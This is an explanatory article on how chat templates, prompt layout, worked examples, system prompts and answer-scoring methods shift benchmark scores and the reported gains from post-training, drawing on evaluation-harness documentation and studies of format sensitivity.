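# How prompt formatting and chat templates change the measured results of post-training

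## What does a model actually read when it is tested?

Prompt formatting is the wording, layout and markup around a question given to a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model almost never receives a benchmark question on its own. Testing software adds an instruction about how to answer, sometimes a few solved examples, and, for the models behind chat assistants, markers that show who is speaking. A *chat template* is the rule that sets these markers and turns a list of messages into the single string of tokens a chat model reads. *Format* covers everything in a question's presentation that leaves its meaning unchanged.

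Format matters a good deal when a score is used to show what a round of training achieved. The usual figure is the *reported gain*, which is the trained model's score minus the starting model's score, both measured with the same testing software. This difference includes both the effect of the training and any effect the format had on one model but not the other, and subtraction alone can't separate the two.

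### Base models and post-training

Training starts with a single task, predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Tokens are the units a model works in, mostly words and pieces of words, and each has a number. This stage produces a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text. Given a question, it may write the answer, or it may write more questions, because questions on the web often appear in lists.

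*Post-training* is all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. Preference training pushes it towards responses that people or other models rated higher. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

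After post-training, a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens, just as a base model does. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a library that runs open models, treats this as the main thing a user has to understand. A user sees speakers and turns on a screen, but the model gets one long string in which certain tokens mark where the turns begin and end.

### From a benchmark item to a score

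A *harness* is the software that builds the prompts, runs the model and scores the outputs. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, or lm-evaluation-harness, is a good example to follow through a test because hundreds of papers have used it and the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, ran its tests with it.

Real test items can be fairly obscure, such as a question about American GDP per head in 1850 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subject areas. EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, a guide to the harness's options for chat models, gives an easier toy item that asks what H2O is and offers hydrogen, water, oxygen and salt. A dataset stores such an item as a row with a question, a list of options and the position of the right one. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* explains that each task has a configuration file with a pattern that turns the row into a text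 prompt. A standard pattern puts "Question:" in front, a letter and a full stop before each option, and "Answer:" at the end. Somebody chose these details, and the same question could have been asked with different ones.

The instruction comes next. Some prompts omit it, while others include a long, emphatic one. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on post-training, shows the MMLU instruction for Tülu 3, an open post-trained model from 2024. It requires concise reasoning and a response that ends with a fixed phrase containing the answer letter in parentheses. The requirement for the final phrase is repeated after the options.

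The prompt may also include solved questions before the real one. This is called *few-shot prompting*, and "5-shot" means five solved questions. Base models depend on these examples because they work by continuing text, and the examples give them a pattern to continue. Lambert gives the customary numbers as five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Post-trained models can answer without examples ("zero-shot"), and by early 2025 that had become the normal way to test them. A developer who follows both customs therefore reports a gain by comparing a base model given solved examples with a post-trained model given none.

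A chat model may also have a *system prompt*, an opening message that sets instructions for the whole conversation. People often confuse it with the chat template. As the machine-learning writer Raschka explains, the system prompt is content, like any other message, and the template specifies how to encode that content and its role. Switching the template can alter the boundary around every message in the conversation, whereas editing the system prompt changes one instruction.

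If the evaluator has turned on the template, the template joins the messages into one string. The tokenizer then turns the string into numbers, which are all the model receives. The harness collects the model's output, may clean it up with a filter, compares it with the right answer, and averages the results over all the items to get the score.

### One question, three renderings

In bare text, the toy item looks like this:

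```
Question: What is H2O?
A. Hydrogen
B. Water
C. Oxygen
D. Salt
Answer:
```

This suits a base model. The last word is a cue, and the likeliest continuation after it is an answer.

An evaluator could instead write the item as a script, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. This looks like a chat, but the tokenizer splits it into the same ordinary text tokens that appear in interviews and forum posts, so a base model can make some sense of it too.

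A real chat template uses *special tokens*, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that mark structure, such as the start or end of a message. The table compares the three renderings. Its last column uses a common style of template that Hugging Face also uses as an example.

| Place in the prompt | Bare text | User/Assistant script | Template with special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, if any | A sentence at the top | A sentence at the top, perhaps after the word "System" | A message of its own, with its own role label |
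| Just before the question | Nothing | The word "User", a colon, a space | A token that opens a message, the role name, a line break |
| Just after the options | The cue "Answer:" | A line break | A token that closes the message, a line break |
| What opens the reply | The same cue | The word "Assistant" and a colon | A token that opens a message, the assistant's role name, a line break |
| How the answer begins | A space, then the letter | A space, then the letter | The letter, with no space |
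| What ends the reply | A stopping rule in the harness | A stopping rule, for instance at the next "User" | A closing token that the model itself produces |

The marker that opens the assistant's turn is easy to leave out, but it signals to the model that it should reply. Hugging Face shows the same chat with and without it. Without the marker, the string ends just after the user's message, and the model may continue that message instead of answering it. The library's `add_generation_prompt` setting adds the marker. In some model families the setting has no effect, because their templates put nothing before a reply.

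Templates also differ between models, even when the models are built from the same base. Hugging Face compares two chat models that different teams built from Mistral-7B, using the same three messages for both. The template for Mistral's own model puts each user message between a pair of instruction markers, leaves the assistant's replies unlabeled, and adds an end-of-sequence token only after those replies. Zephyr-7B's template puts a speaker label on its own line before every message and adds the token after every message. A prompt formatted correctly for one model is therefore in the wrong format for the other.

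### Why post-training makes the template matter

The reason lies in what SFT optimises. Write T(x) for a question x after the template has wrapped it, and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the example response. Training adjusts the model to make this sum as large as possible:

log p(y₁ | T(x)) + log p(y₂ | T(x), y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | T(x), y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every term is a probability given T(x). The sum has no term for the same question in another template, so how well the model behaves there depends on how far its learning carries over. It often carries over well. Raschka notes that a model can still answer under a mismatched format, especially when the request is simple, but that reliability tends to drop. He lists failures that a test of knowledge isn't meant to measure: echoing the user, writing both sides of the conversation, ignoring the system message or stopping in the wrong place.

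The model also learns from the boundary tokens. Many training pipelines compute the loss only on the response, so the model doesn't learn to predict the prompt, but the prompt tokens remain in the input and still affect its predictions. The assistant's marker shows where a response starts. The closing token usually counts as part of the response, so the model learns to stop. RLVR increases the dependence on format because it rewards answers the model wrote inside a particular template, often with a particular instruction about where to put the final answer. A model's *native format* is the template and prompt wording it was post-trained on.

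A base model has no native format of this kind and may have seen the template's special tokens rarely or never. Using the same prompt for both models is therefore less neutral than it sounds. A prompt in the chat template is familiar to the trained model but may be meaningless to the base model, while plain text with five solved examples favours the base model. Evaluators have to choose some format, and which one they should choose is a question of standards, discussed later.

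### Two ways to score an answer

The harness can score the toy item without having the model write anything. It takes the prompt as context and measures how probable the model finds each option as a continuation. EleutherAI's *LM Base Class* gives the quantity: the log-probabilities of the continuation's tokens, added up. For an option c made of tokens c₁ to cₘ after a context x, that is

log P(c | x) = log p(c₁ | x) + log p(c₂ | x, c₁) + … + log p(cₘ | x, c₁, …, cₘ₋₁)

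In the simplest version, the model's answer is the option with the highest total probability. The options can be single letters or the full text of the answers. Using the full text penalizes longer answers, because each extra token multiplies the total by another probability below one. An option of two tokens at 0.5 each has a total of 0.25 and loses to a one-token option at 0.3.

The other method has the model generate text until a stopping point, then uses an *extractor* to find the final answer, typically by searching for a pattern such as a letter in parentheses after a set phrase. The harness then compares the extracted answer with the correct one. This method is closer to how people use models, and it lets the model reason before answering. It also adds a new source of error, because the extractor can miss a correct answer written in an unexpected format.

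Comparing the probabilities of the answer options and extracting an answer from generated text can give different results for the same model and prompt. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model gives probability 0.20 to B, 0.05 to A, 0.03 to C and 0.02 to D, and spreads the other 0.70 over different tokens, including 0.40 on "The". Comparing the options gives B, which is correct. If the model instead generates its most likely continuation, the text starts with "The", and the score depends on how the sentence continues and whether the extractor can find an answer in it. Comparing options therefore gives credit to a model that ranks the correct option highest but hasn't learned to present it as an answer. Base models are often in that position, which Lambert gives as the reason the comparison became standard for them, while generation and extraction have been standard for post-trained models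 since about 2024.

Comparing answer options requires the probabilities the model assigns to them. EleutherAI lists the chat services of OpenAI and Anthropic among those that don't supply these probabilities to its harness, so the harness can score only the text those models generate. A table can therefore show an open base model and a commercial chat model under the same benchmark name, even though their scores come from different procedures.

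The harness also makes it easy to switch between procedures. EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* lists four ready-made layouts for the same dataset, which users select by adding a suffix to the task's name. `mcqa` shows lettered options and compares probabilities, while `cloze` compares probabilities without letters. `generate` shows letters and extracts one from the model's text, and `cot` asks for step-by-step reasoning and a free-form answer.

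### Where two honest evaluations diverge

Two teams acting in good faith can test the same model on the same benchmark with the same harness and still send the model different strings.

The template itself is the most basic difference. In lm-evaluation-harness it is off unless the evaluator turns it on with `--apply_chat_template`. EleutherAI's *Entry Points*, which prints the source code of the main functions, shows that if someone forgets the option when running a chat model, the harness logs a warning and continues. The warning depends on a crude check for the letters "inst" or "chat" in the model's description, so Mistral-7B-Instruct triggers it but Zephyr-7B, which needs its template just as much, does not. Even with the option on, the choice of template can matter, because some models come with several named templates. If a model has none, the harness may fall back on a generic template,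 with a warning that this is "very error-prone" because developers often train with something else.

A system message can be added or dropped without the evaluator noticing. Evaluators can supply one with `--system_instruction`, but if they don't, the template may insert its own, because a template is a small program that can contain a default message. AISBench's *Meta Template*, from the documentation of another testing tool, explains that developers often start every training conversation with a fixed instruction, for instance that the model is a helpful and harmless assistant, and that a test should reproduce the agreed form for the model to perform at its best. Such a default message is part of the native format, but two teams whose copies of the template differ will not be running the same test. Some templates instead reject system messages with an error. According to the release notes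 collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, when the harness runs a model with such a template through vLLM, a program for fast inference, it now drops the system message and continues, so the model never receives an instruction that is still in the evaluator's command.

When the chat template is on, the harness can lay out the five worked examples in two ways. It can put them all in a single user message with the unsolved question, or it can spread them over turns, with a user asking each question and an assistant replying with a letter. The second layout gives the model a history in which it seems to have already answered five times with a bare letter, which strongly hints that the sixth reply should take the same form. Spreading is the default on the command line when the template is on, and `--fewshot_as_multiturn false` turns it off. For people who call the harness from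 Python, the setting defaults to true in `simple_evaluate` and to false in the lower-level `evaluate`. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) record in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* that, until version 0.4.12, a bug could put the answers to the worked examples in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, inside the user's messages when a chat template was on.

Whitespace that makes no difference to a human reader can matter to a model. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* sets the defaults as one space between a question and its answer and a blank line between worked examples. Turning on the chat template removes the space between question and answer. In EleutherAI's example, a question about the color of the sky, the text without the template is "Answer:", then a space, then "blue". With the template, the user's message ends in "Answer:", the marker for the assistant's turn follows,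 and "blue" comes directly after the marker.

The space matters because the harness scores it as part of the answer. The harness measures the probability of a space followed by B without the template, and of B alone with it. Most tokenizers encode those two strings as different tokens. Chat models are rarely if ever trained on replies that start with a space after an assistant marker, so including the space would mean comparing four options that the model assigns very low probability. The current rule avoids this, but it was only introduced in version 0.4.6. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, the release notes for version 0.4.7, list it as a backwards-incompatible change that particularly affects multiple-choice tasks. The same command may therefore produce different prompts before and after the change.

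Special tokens can double up in a similar way. A template usually writes its own start-of-sequence token. If a script renders the chat as text and then tokenizes it with default settings, the tokenizer may add another. Raschka points out that the prompt looks almost identical when printed, even though the extra token can change what the model does.

Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. The setting that turns it on or off often works through the prompt format. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* describes passing `enable_thinking` as an argument to the chat template, and NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* adds that some models take a special instruction in the system prompt instead. An evaluator who does neither still tests the model with reasoning either on or off. In NVIDIA's serving software, an unset option leaves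 the model's or the template's default in place, according to *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*.

Comparing options also works badly for reasoning models. The comparison measures how likely each option is immediately after the assistant's marker, where a reasoning model would begin its reasoning, so the model can't reason before the options are scored. Until May 2026 the harness let evaluators combine reasoning with this comparison. Sutawika and colleagues write that such configurations "previously failed silently"; version 0.4.12 rejects them. For tests on generated text, it now also requires evaluators to specify the token that ends the reasoning, so that the harness can remove the reasoning before extracting an answer.

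Few of these differences would show up in a results table that gives only the model, the benchmark and the number of worked examples, but they are visible in the prompts. EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* lists two options for inspecting them. `--write_out` prints the prompts for the first few items, and `--log_samples` saves every input and output of a run.

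## How far do scores move when only the format changes?

Papers have rarely reported the seemingly minor choices that go into a prompt, such as its layout. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changing only the layout affects scores. Much of the later research on format starts from this study. It also introduced the usual measure, *spread*, which is a model's best score minus its worst on one task across a set of formats.

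### A grammar of equivalent formats

Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar to define which formats mean the same thing. Its basic unit is a field, made of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. A format joins several fields with something such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars. For tasks with answer options, the grammar also sets how to number the options (with letters or Roman numerals, for example) and which brackets to put around the numbers.

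Two formats are equivalent if the same rules produce them and their descriptors match apart from capital letters. The following two formats qualify:

```
Passage: {text} || Answer: {text}
```

```
PASSAGE {text}
ANSWER {text}
```

Changing "Passage" to "Text" would break the equivalence, because the new word might have a slightly different meaning. The team also kept the worked examples and their order fixed. This strict test leaves out most of what evaluators vary in practice, including the chat template and the wording of the instruction.

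For formats p₁ to pₙ, a dataset D and a score m, the definition is

spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

### How FormatSpread searches

A task can have hundreds of equivalent formats, and running every question in every format takes a lot of compute. Sclar and colleagues therefore wrote a search procedure, FormatSpread, that treats each format as a slot machine with an unknown payout rate and each correct answer as a payout.

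1. Sample a set of formats, for example 320, all equivalent to the task's original one.
2. Give each format a probability distribution over its true accuracy. After S correct answers in N questions, this is a Beta distribution with parameters α + S and β + N − S, where α and β encode the starting guess.
3. Draw one random accuracy from each format's distribution and pick the format with the highest draw.
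4. Run that format on a small batch of questions it hasn't seen, update its distribution, and return to step 3.
5. When half the budget is gone, keep all the results and switch to picking the lowest draw, in order to find the worst format.

This selection method, called Thompson sampling, uses most of its runs on formats that could plausibly be the best or the worst. For a task with 2,500 questions and 320 formats, it estimates the spread to within 2 points using 5% of the possible runs.

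A simpler search would start from one format and keep making small changes that raise the score. That works only if neighbouring formats tend to have related scores. Sclar and colleagues tested this by making two small changes in a row and counting how often accuracy rose both times or fell both times. This happened about 33% of the time, which is what you would expect if the three scores were in random order.

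### Typical and extreme spreads in 2023

The study covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with LLaMA-2 in three sizes, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and GPT-3.5. Its best-known result, a difference of 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats on LLaMA-2-13B, is an extreme case. Changing single characters could have an effect this large. On a task that asks what kind of stereotype a passage contains, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four possible answers would score about 25%, so the model was systematically choosing wrong answers when the prompt used colons.

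Typical spreads were much smaller. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, though a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The two models' results aren't directly comparable, because the team scored LLaMA-2 by comparing answer probabilities and GPT-3.5 from its written answers.

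The spread between the best and worst formats also tends to grow with the number of formats tested. Sclar and colleagues expected about 17% of tasks to gain at least 5 points of spread when the sample grew from 10 formats to 20. Chance alone also produces some spread. Suppose ten formats all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on its own random sample of 1,000 questions. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the best score will beat the worst by about 4.5 points on average. Chance probably added less than this in the study, because all formats shared the same questions, but a spread of a few points is still weak evidence that the formats differ.

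These are old models, and the prompts contained one or five worked examples, which is no longer the usual way to test a post-trained model. More recent measurements cover the chat template, the worked examples and the system prompt, each of which affects scores differently.

### Chat template on or off

Two studies support using a model's native chat template. In Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024), Furman ran seven open chat models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required output format. All seven models scored higher with their own template than without it. Zephyr-7B gained the most, 39%, but was still the weakest of the seven. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports a similar effect on a more practical task. With native templates, the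 validity of the models' screening judgements rose from 0.622 to 0.781 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.287 to 0.576 for Gemma-2-2B.

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They study what happens when a model skips or repeats some of its layers, but they first had to choose a prompt for maths questions. They ran 200 questions with and without the chat template, keeping the wording the same. Accuracy was lower with the template on all six models (last two columns of the table). The two columns before those compare prompts with and without one worked example, using a separate run of 10,000 questions without a template.

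| Model | No example | One example | One example, no template (200 questions) | One example, template (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 16.3% | 19.3% | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1% | 22.6% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7% | 37.0% | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 33.7% | 34.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5% | 34.8% | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 19.2% | 20.5% | 2.5% |

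The median drop is about 11 points, but the individual results need careful interpretation. The drop for Qwen3-8B is one question out of 200, and the drop for Qwen2.5-3B is four. For three of the models, the template condition also added a system message. The biggest problem is that the team cut off every answer after 50 tokens. A chat model that begins by explaining its working may reach that limit before it gives an answer. Westerhoff and colleagues documented this for Qwen3-32B even without the template. On the hardest questions, three quarters of its replies contained no final answer at 50 tokens, and raising the limit to 1,024 tokens increased accuracy from 5.6% to 37.0%. The 39-point loss with the template may therefore be mostly due to unfinished answers.

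*The Powerless Noise* (2026) tests this explanation more cleanly, on a question-answering task with and without documents in the prompt. With no documents, turning on the chat template raised Llama 3's accuracy from 14.6% to 67.5%. With fourteen documents, the same change lowered it from 67.9% to 35.2%. A longer output limit raised the two scores with the template on to 77.7% and 80.8%, so the original limit caused most of the apparent interaction between template and documents.

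*CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B in its native format and in the Alpaca format, a plain-text layout with headings for the instruction and the response. On a suite of eight varied tasks, the model averaged 0.31 in the Alpaca format and 0.21 in its own. The largest drops in the native format were on tasks that need structured output, such as code completion. On a second suite, of 19 dialogue tasks, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.35, but only because large differences offset each other. In the native format, scores on free-text tasks were 0.4 to 0.8 lower, and scores on tasks that ask for a choice were higher by similar amounts.

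The native template is a reasonable default for a chat model, but it doesn't reliably give the highest score. It helped most on tests that called for the kind of reply the model learned to give in conversation, and did worst on tests that required only a short answer in a fixed format.

### Worked examples

The table also shows that adding one worked example to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0.1% to 22.6% and Qwen3-32B from 0.5% to 34.8%. The example asked for 1+1 and gave the answer 2 in the required box, so it can't have taught either model any mathematics. The original instruction asked for an answer in the form of a box containing the word "ANSWER", and Qwen3-8B copied that placeholder literally in 44% of its replies. Other models started reasoning and ran out of tokens. The example fixed most of these failures, except on LLaMA-3.2-3B, which had little trouble with the box in the first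 place.

The placement of the example also matters. In another comparison, Westerhoff and colleagues used the chat template throughout and added the same trivial example as an earlier turn, with the boxed answer as the assistant's reply. On 10,000 questions, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 31.2% to 51.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.1% to 30.0%, while Qwen2.5-7B's stayed at 35.0%. Qwen3-32B scored 1.0% in the 200-question test, where the example and the new question were in one user message. The wording also differed between the two tests, so the difference can't be attributed to layout alone.

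Including examples in the prompt can also lower scores when a task needs reasoning. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three examples lowered scores in mathematics and science but helped most models with question answering and summarisation. The examples gave answers without any working, and the models probably copied this and skipped the reasoning they would otherwise have written out. Examples that show their working avoid this harm but may add little. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that on two standard sets of maths problems, strong recent models gained little or nothing from them compared with a prompt with no examples, even after the quality of the examples was improved.

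Reasoning models' scores seem to depend fairly little on the exact number of examples. In *LogiNumSynth* (2025), which generates logic problems with numbers, Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 83.8% with two examples and 84.1% with three. But adding one example is a small change, and in the same experiments extra examples could hurt some models' performance.

A few-shot prompt can still lower a frontier model's score. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used the standard few-shot prompts of LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. On five classification tasks, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored above 87% on each. When the team removed the examples from one task where GPT-5.4 had done badly with them, the model answered 143 of 154 questions correctly (92.9%). Someone who saw only the few-shot results would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was poor at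 reading contracts.

### System prompts

Changes to the system prompt usually have small effects. The best measurement comes from *Dating the Model* (2026), which varied only the date in the system prompt, across nine models and six datasets. The largest effects were 6% on multiple-choice questions, 7% on code generation and 14% on mathematical reasoning. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more sensitive to the date. Some systems insert the current date into the system prompt without telling the user, so the same test can use a different prompt on a different day.

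The same study also tested six wordings of the system prompt, and accuracy typically varied as much as it had with the dates. The standard deviation was 0.78% of the mean, or about half a point for a model that scores 70%. Both effects are usually small enough to ignore, although the 14% case is as large as many reported gains from post-training.

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), five paraphrases of the system prompt only modestly changed the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The model had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Giving a model a character to play is a bigger change than paraphrasing its prompt. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), one such persona clearly lowered Qwen3-8B's scores but had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B's. The developers'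 default prompt tended to give the best results.

### The same problem in several layouts

Some recent benchmarks vary the whole presentation of a problem. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) introduced StateBench in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. It tests whether a model can keep track of values as they change. Each problem gives the starting values of some variables and a list of updates, such as setting a variable to a new number or swapping two variables. The model picks the final state from five candidates. A program generates the problems, so it can write the same underlying problem in six ways, for instance as computer code, as edits to spreadsheet cells or as instructions for painting cubes.

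The easiest format imitates RULER, an existing test of how well models use long inputs. On the simplest kind of problem, where a variable never changes its value, small base models scored near 100% in this format and near chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet edits. Base models with 7 billion parameters varied less between formats, but they too handled long sequences better in the RULER style. For their main results, Petty and colleagues took each model's best score over the six formats. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do at all, but a weaker guide to how it would perform on a spreadsheet. They also tested four frontier models, but their main results for those models aren't broken down by format.

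Other studies do have such figures for commercial models, and they vary a lot from model to model:

- In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), models had to obey 40 or 80 instructions at once, laid out as plain text, as prose or as a table. Claude Haiku and most of the other models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-text score. Gemini Flash fell by up to 18 points, often because fragments of its hidden reasoning appeared where the essay should have been.
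- *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tried four prompt formats on 50 calculations for electricity networks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was three times as large in its worst format as in its best. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error varied by a factor of about 1.4, and its worst format was Gemini's best.
- *AcuityBench* (2026) asked how urgently a patient needs care, either as an exam-style question or within a conversation. On 527 clear cases Claude Opus 4.7 did 12.6 points better on the exam version and Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.2 points worse, while GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% on both.

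The last comparison is a format change only in a loose sense, because a conversation calls for a different kind of reply than an exam question. It is still a reason to be wary of using a single correction factor, since the average gap across the models would be small and hardly any model's own gap would be close to it.

### Does sensitivity shrink with scale or instruction tuning?

Larger models are often less sensitive to prompt changes, but not always. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads at every size of LLaMA-2. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a later measurement on the LLaMA-2 chat models, where the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 at 7B to 0.156 at 70B. StateBench and *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) both suggest that sensitivity falls with size. In the latter, Qwen3.5-27B scored 91.8% without worked examples and at least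 96.7% with any of five mixes of examples, while Qwen3.5-2B scored 58.2% without examples and below 40% with every mix. The *AcuityBench* results show no clear trend among frontier models.

Instruction tuning doesn't remove sensitivity to format either. In 2023, the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B still had large spreads in its scores across formats. In the résumé study, switching to the native template made the models better at the task, but they still changed their decisions when only the presentation of a résumé changed. The rate of changed decisions fell from 36% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 36% to 46% for Gemma-2-2B.

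Fine-tuning on one narrow format can make a model more sensitive to changes in format. *Augur* (2026), which describes a system that simulates how people might react to a new product or policy, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to choose among five actions and then tested it with two prompts. The model got 73% right (8 of 11 cases) with the deployed system's prompt and 0% with a generic one, because it named actions outside the permitted five. Scores changed less between prompts for the base version and a smaller fine-tuned model. Eleven cases are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, but the direction is what one would expect from SFT.

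### Training on many templates

If training on one format makes a model depend on it, training on several should reduce that dependence. Sadrieh tested this idea carefully in a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, fine-tuning four base models (Llama at 1B and 8B parameters, Qwen3 at 0.6B and 8B) on up to 48 datasets. The models were then tested on 11 datasets with task types absent from training, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People wrote the templates, between 4 and 15 per dataset before filtering. These differ in wording as well as layout, so they vary more than the formats in Sclar and colleagues' grammar.

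Sadrieh also argues that the gap between the best and the worst template misses much of the problem. Imagine two templates and 100 questions. The model answers the first 50 correctly with one template and the other 50 correctly with the other. Both templates score 50%, so the spread is zero, yet every single answer depends on the template. To catch this, Sadrieh computes a variance for each question:

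v = (1/k) × Σ (sₗ − s̄)²

In this formula, k is the number of templates, sₗ is the score with template l, and s̄ is the average score over templates. The main measure averages v over only the questions that the model can solve with at least one template, because a model that always fails would otherwise look perfectly stable. On average, about 54% of the gap between the best and worst templates for a single question came from such interactions, which no fixed ranking of templates could explain.

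The simplest method, mixing all the templates at random, raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on a single template, depending on the model. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. In separate runs on the two small models, adding templates also generally raised the score on the worst template and lowered the variance per question. On the kinds of task seen in training, the first few additional templates produced most of the improvement.

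Scores remained sensitive to the template even after training. The gap between the best and worst template was 34% of the average score on the larger Llama model and 57% on the smaller one. The 8B models had much lower variance per question than the small ones. This looks like an effect of scale, but the training methods also differed. Sadrieh updated all the weights of the small models and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the large ones. Qwen3 was also an exception to the pattern, since its gap between best and worst template was wider at 8B than at 0.6B.

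Part of the difficulty may come from how training combines the templates. Each template produces its own gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the weights. On the 1B Llama model, at least two templates had gradients in opposite directions for 57% of the weights, and averaging them shrank the gradient by about a fifth. To handle this conflict, Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES drops the smallest 20% of entries in each template's gradient, picks the direction with the larger total magnitude for each weight, and averages only the entries that agree with it. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops entries at random instead.

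On the two small models, these methods roughly halved the variance per question. The advantage disappeared on the 8B models, possibly because LoRA updates don't combine well weight by weight. The gap between the best and worst template hardly changed at any size. Sadrieh also examined six questions on which an ordinary model's answers had depended heavily on the template. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer with every template on four of them, but on one of those four the answer was always wrong.

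## Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

A change of format can cost a model points in two ways. The model may give a different answer, or it may give the same answer in a form that the scorer misreads. Take the toy question about H2O, where the right option is B, and an extractor that looks for "The answer is" followed by a letter in parentheses. Suppose the model normally gets the point, and a reworded prompt then produces one of these replies:

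```
The answer is (C).
H2O is water, so I'd go with B.
```

Both replies score zero, so a results table would show the same loss for each. In the reply with C, the new wording changed the model's answer. The reply with B is still correct, and only the extractor failed.

A parser's misreading of answers can account for an entire measured effect. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) used a strict parser that marked 154 of 400 responses correct in one condition and none of 400 in another, an apparent effect of 38.5 percentage points. Every response marked wrong contained the right answer plus a citation marker. After they deleted the marker, all 800 responses were scored as correct.

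### Replacing rigid scoring with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of the sensitivity reported in the literature comes from the scoring. They tested four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six benchmarks are multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond. The others ask for written answers to questions about stories (NarrativeQA), competition mathematics (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

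Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, based on paraphrases by GPT-4o. The multiple-choice templates differed in instruction wording, option labels and the form the answer should take. On MATH, the worked examples changed too.

Hua and colleagues then compared two kinds of scoring. Rigid scoring used each benchmark's usual method: comparing option probabilities for multiple choice, counting shared words for NarrativeQA, and simplifying and comparing expressions for MATH. The other kind used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, giving it the question, the reference answer and the model's reply and asking whether the two answers matched.

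On ARC-Challenge, rigid scoring put Gemma-2's accuracy anywhere from 25%, which is chance, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, the model averaged 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation above 3 points, so this is probably a misprint.)

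The ranking of the models also became more consistent across templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table's last column comes from human graders, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge, same models | Questions with the same result on all 12 templates |
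|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rigid scorer | 0.81 | 88% |

The improvement also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, where scoring with the judge cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised the average from 37% to 56%. Sclar and colleagues also compared option probabilities when they tested LLaMA-2, so this scoring method may have caused some of the large spreads they measured.

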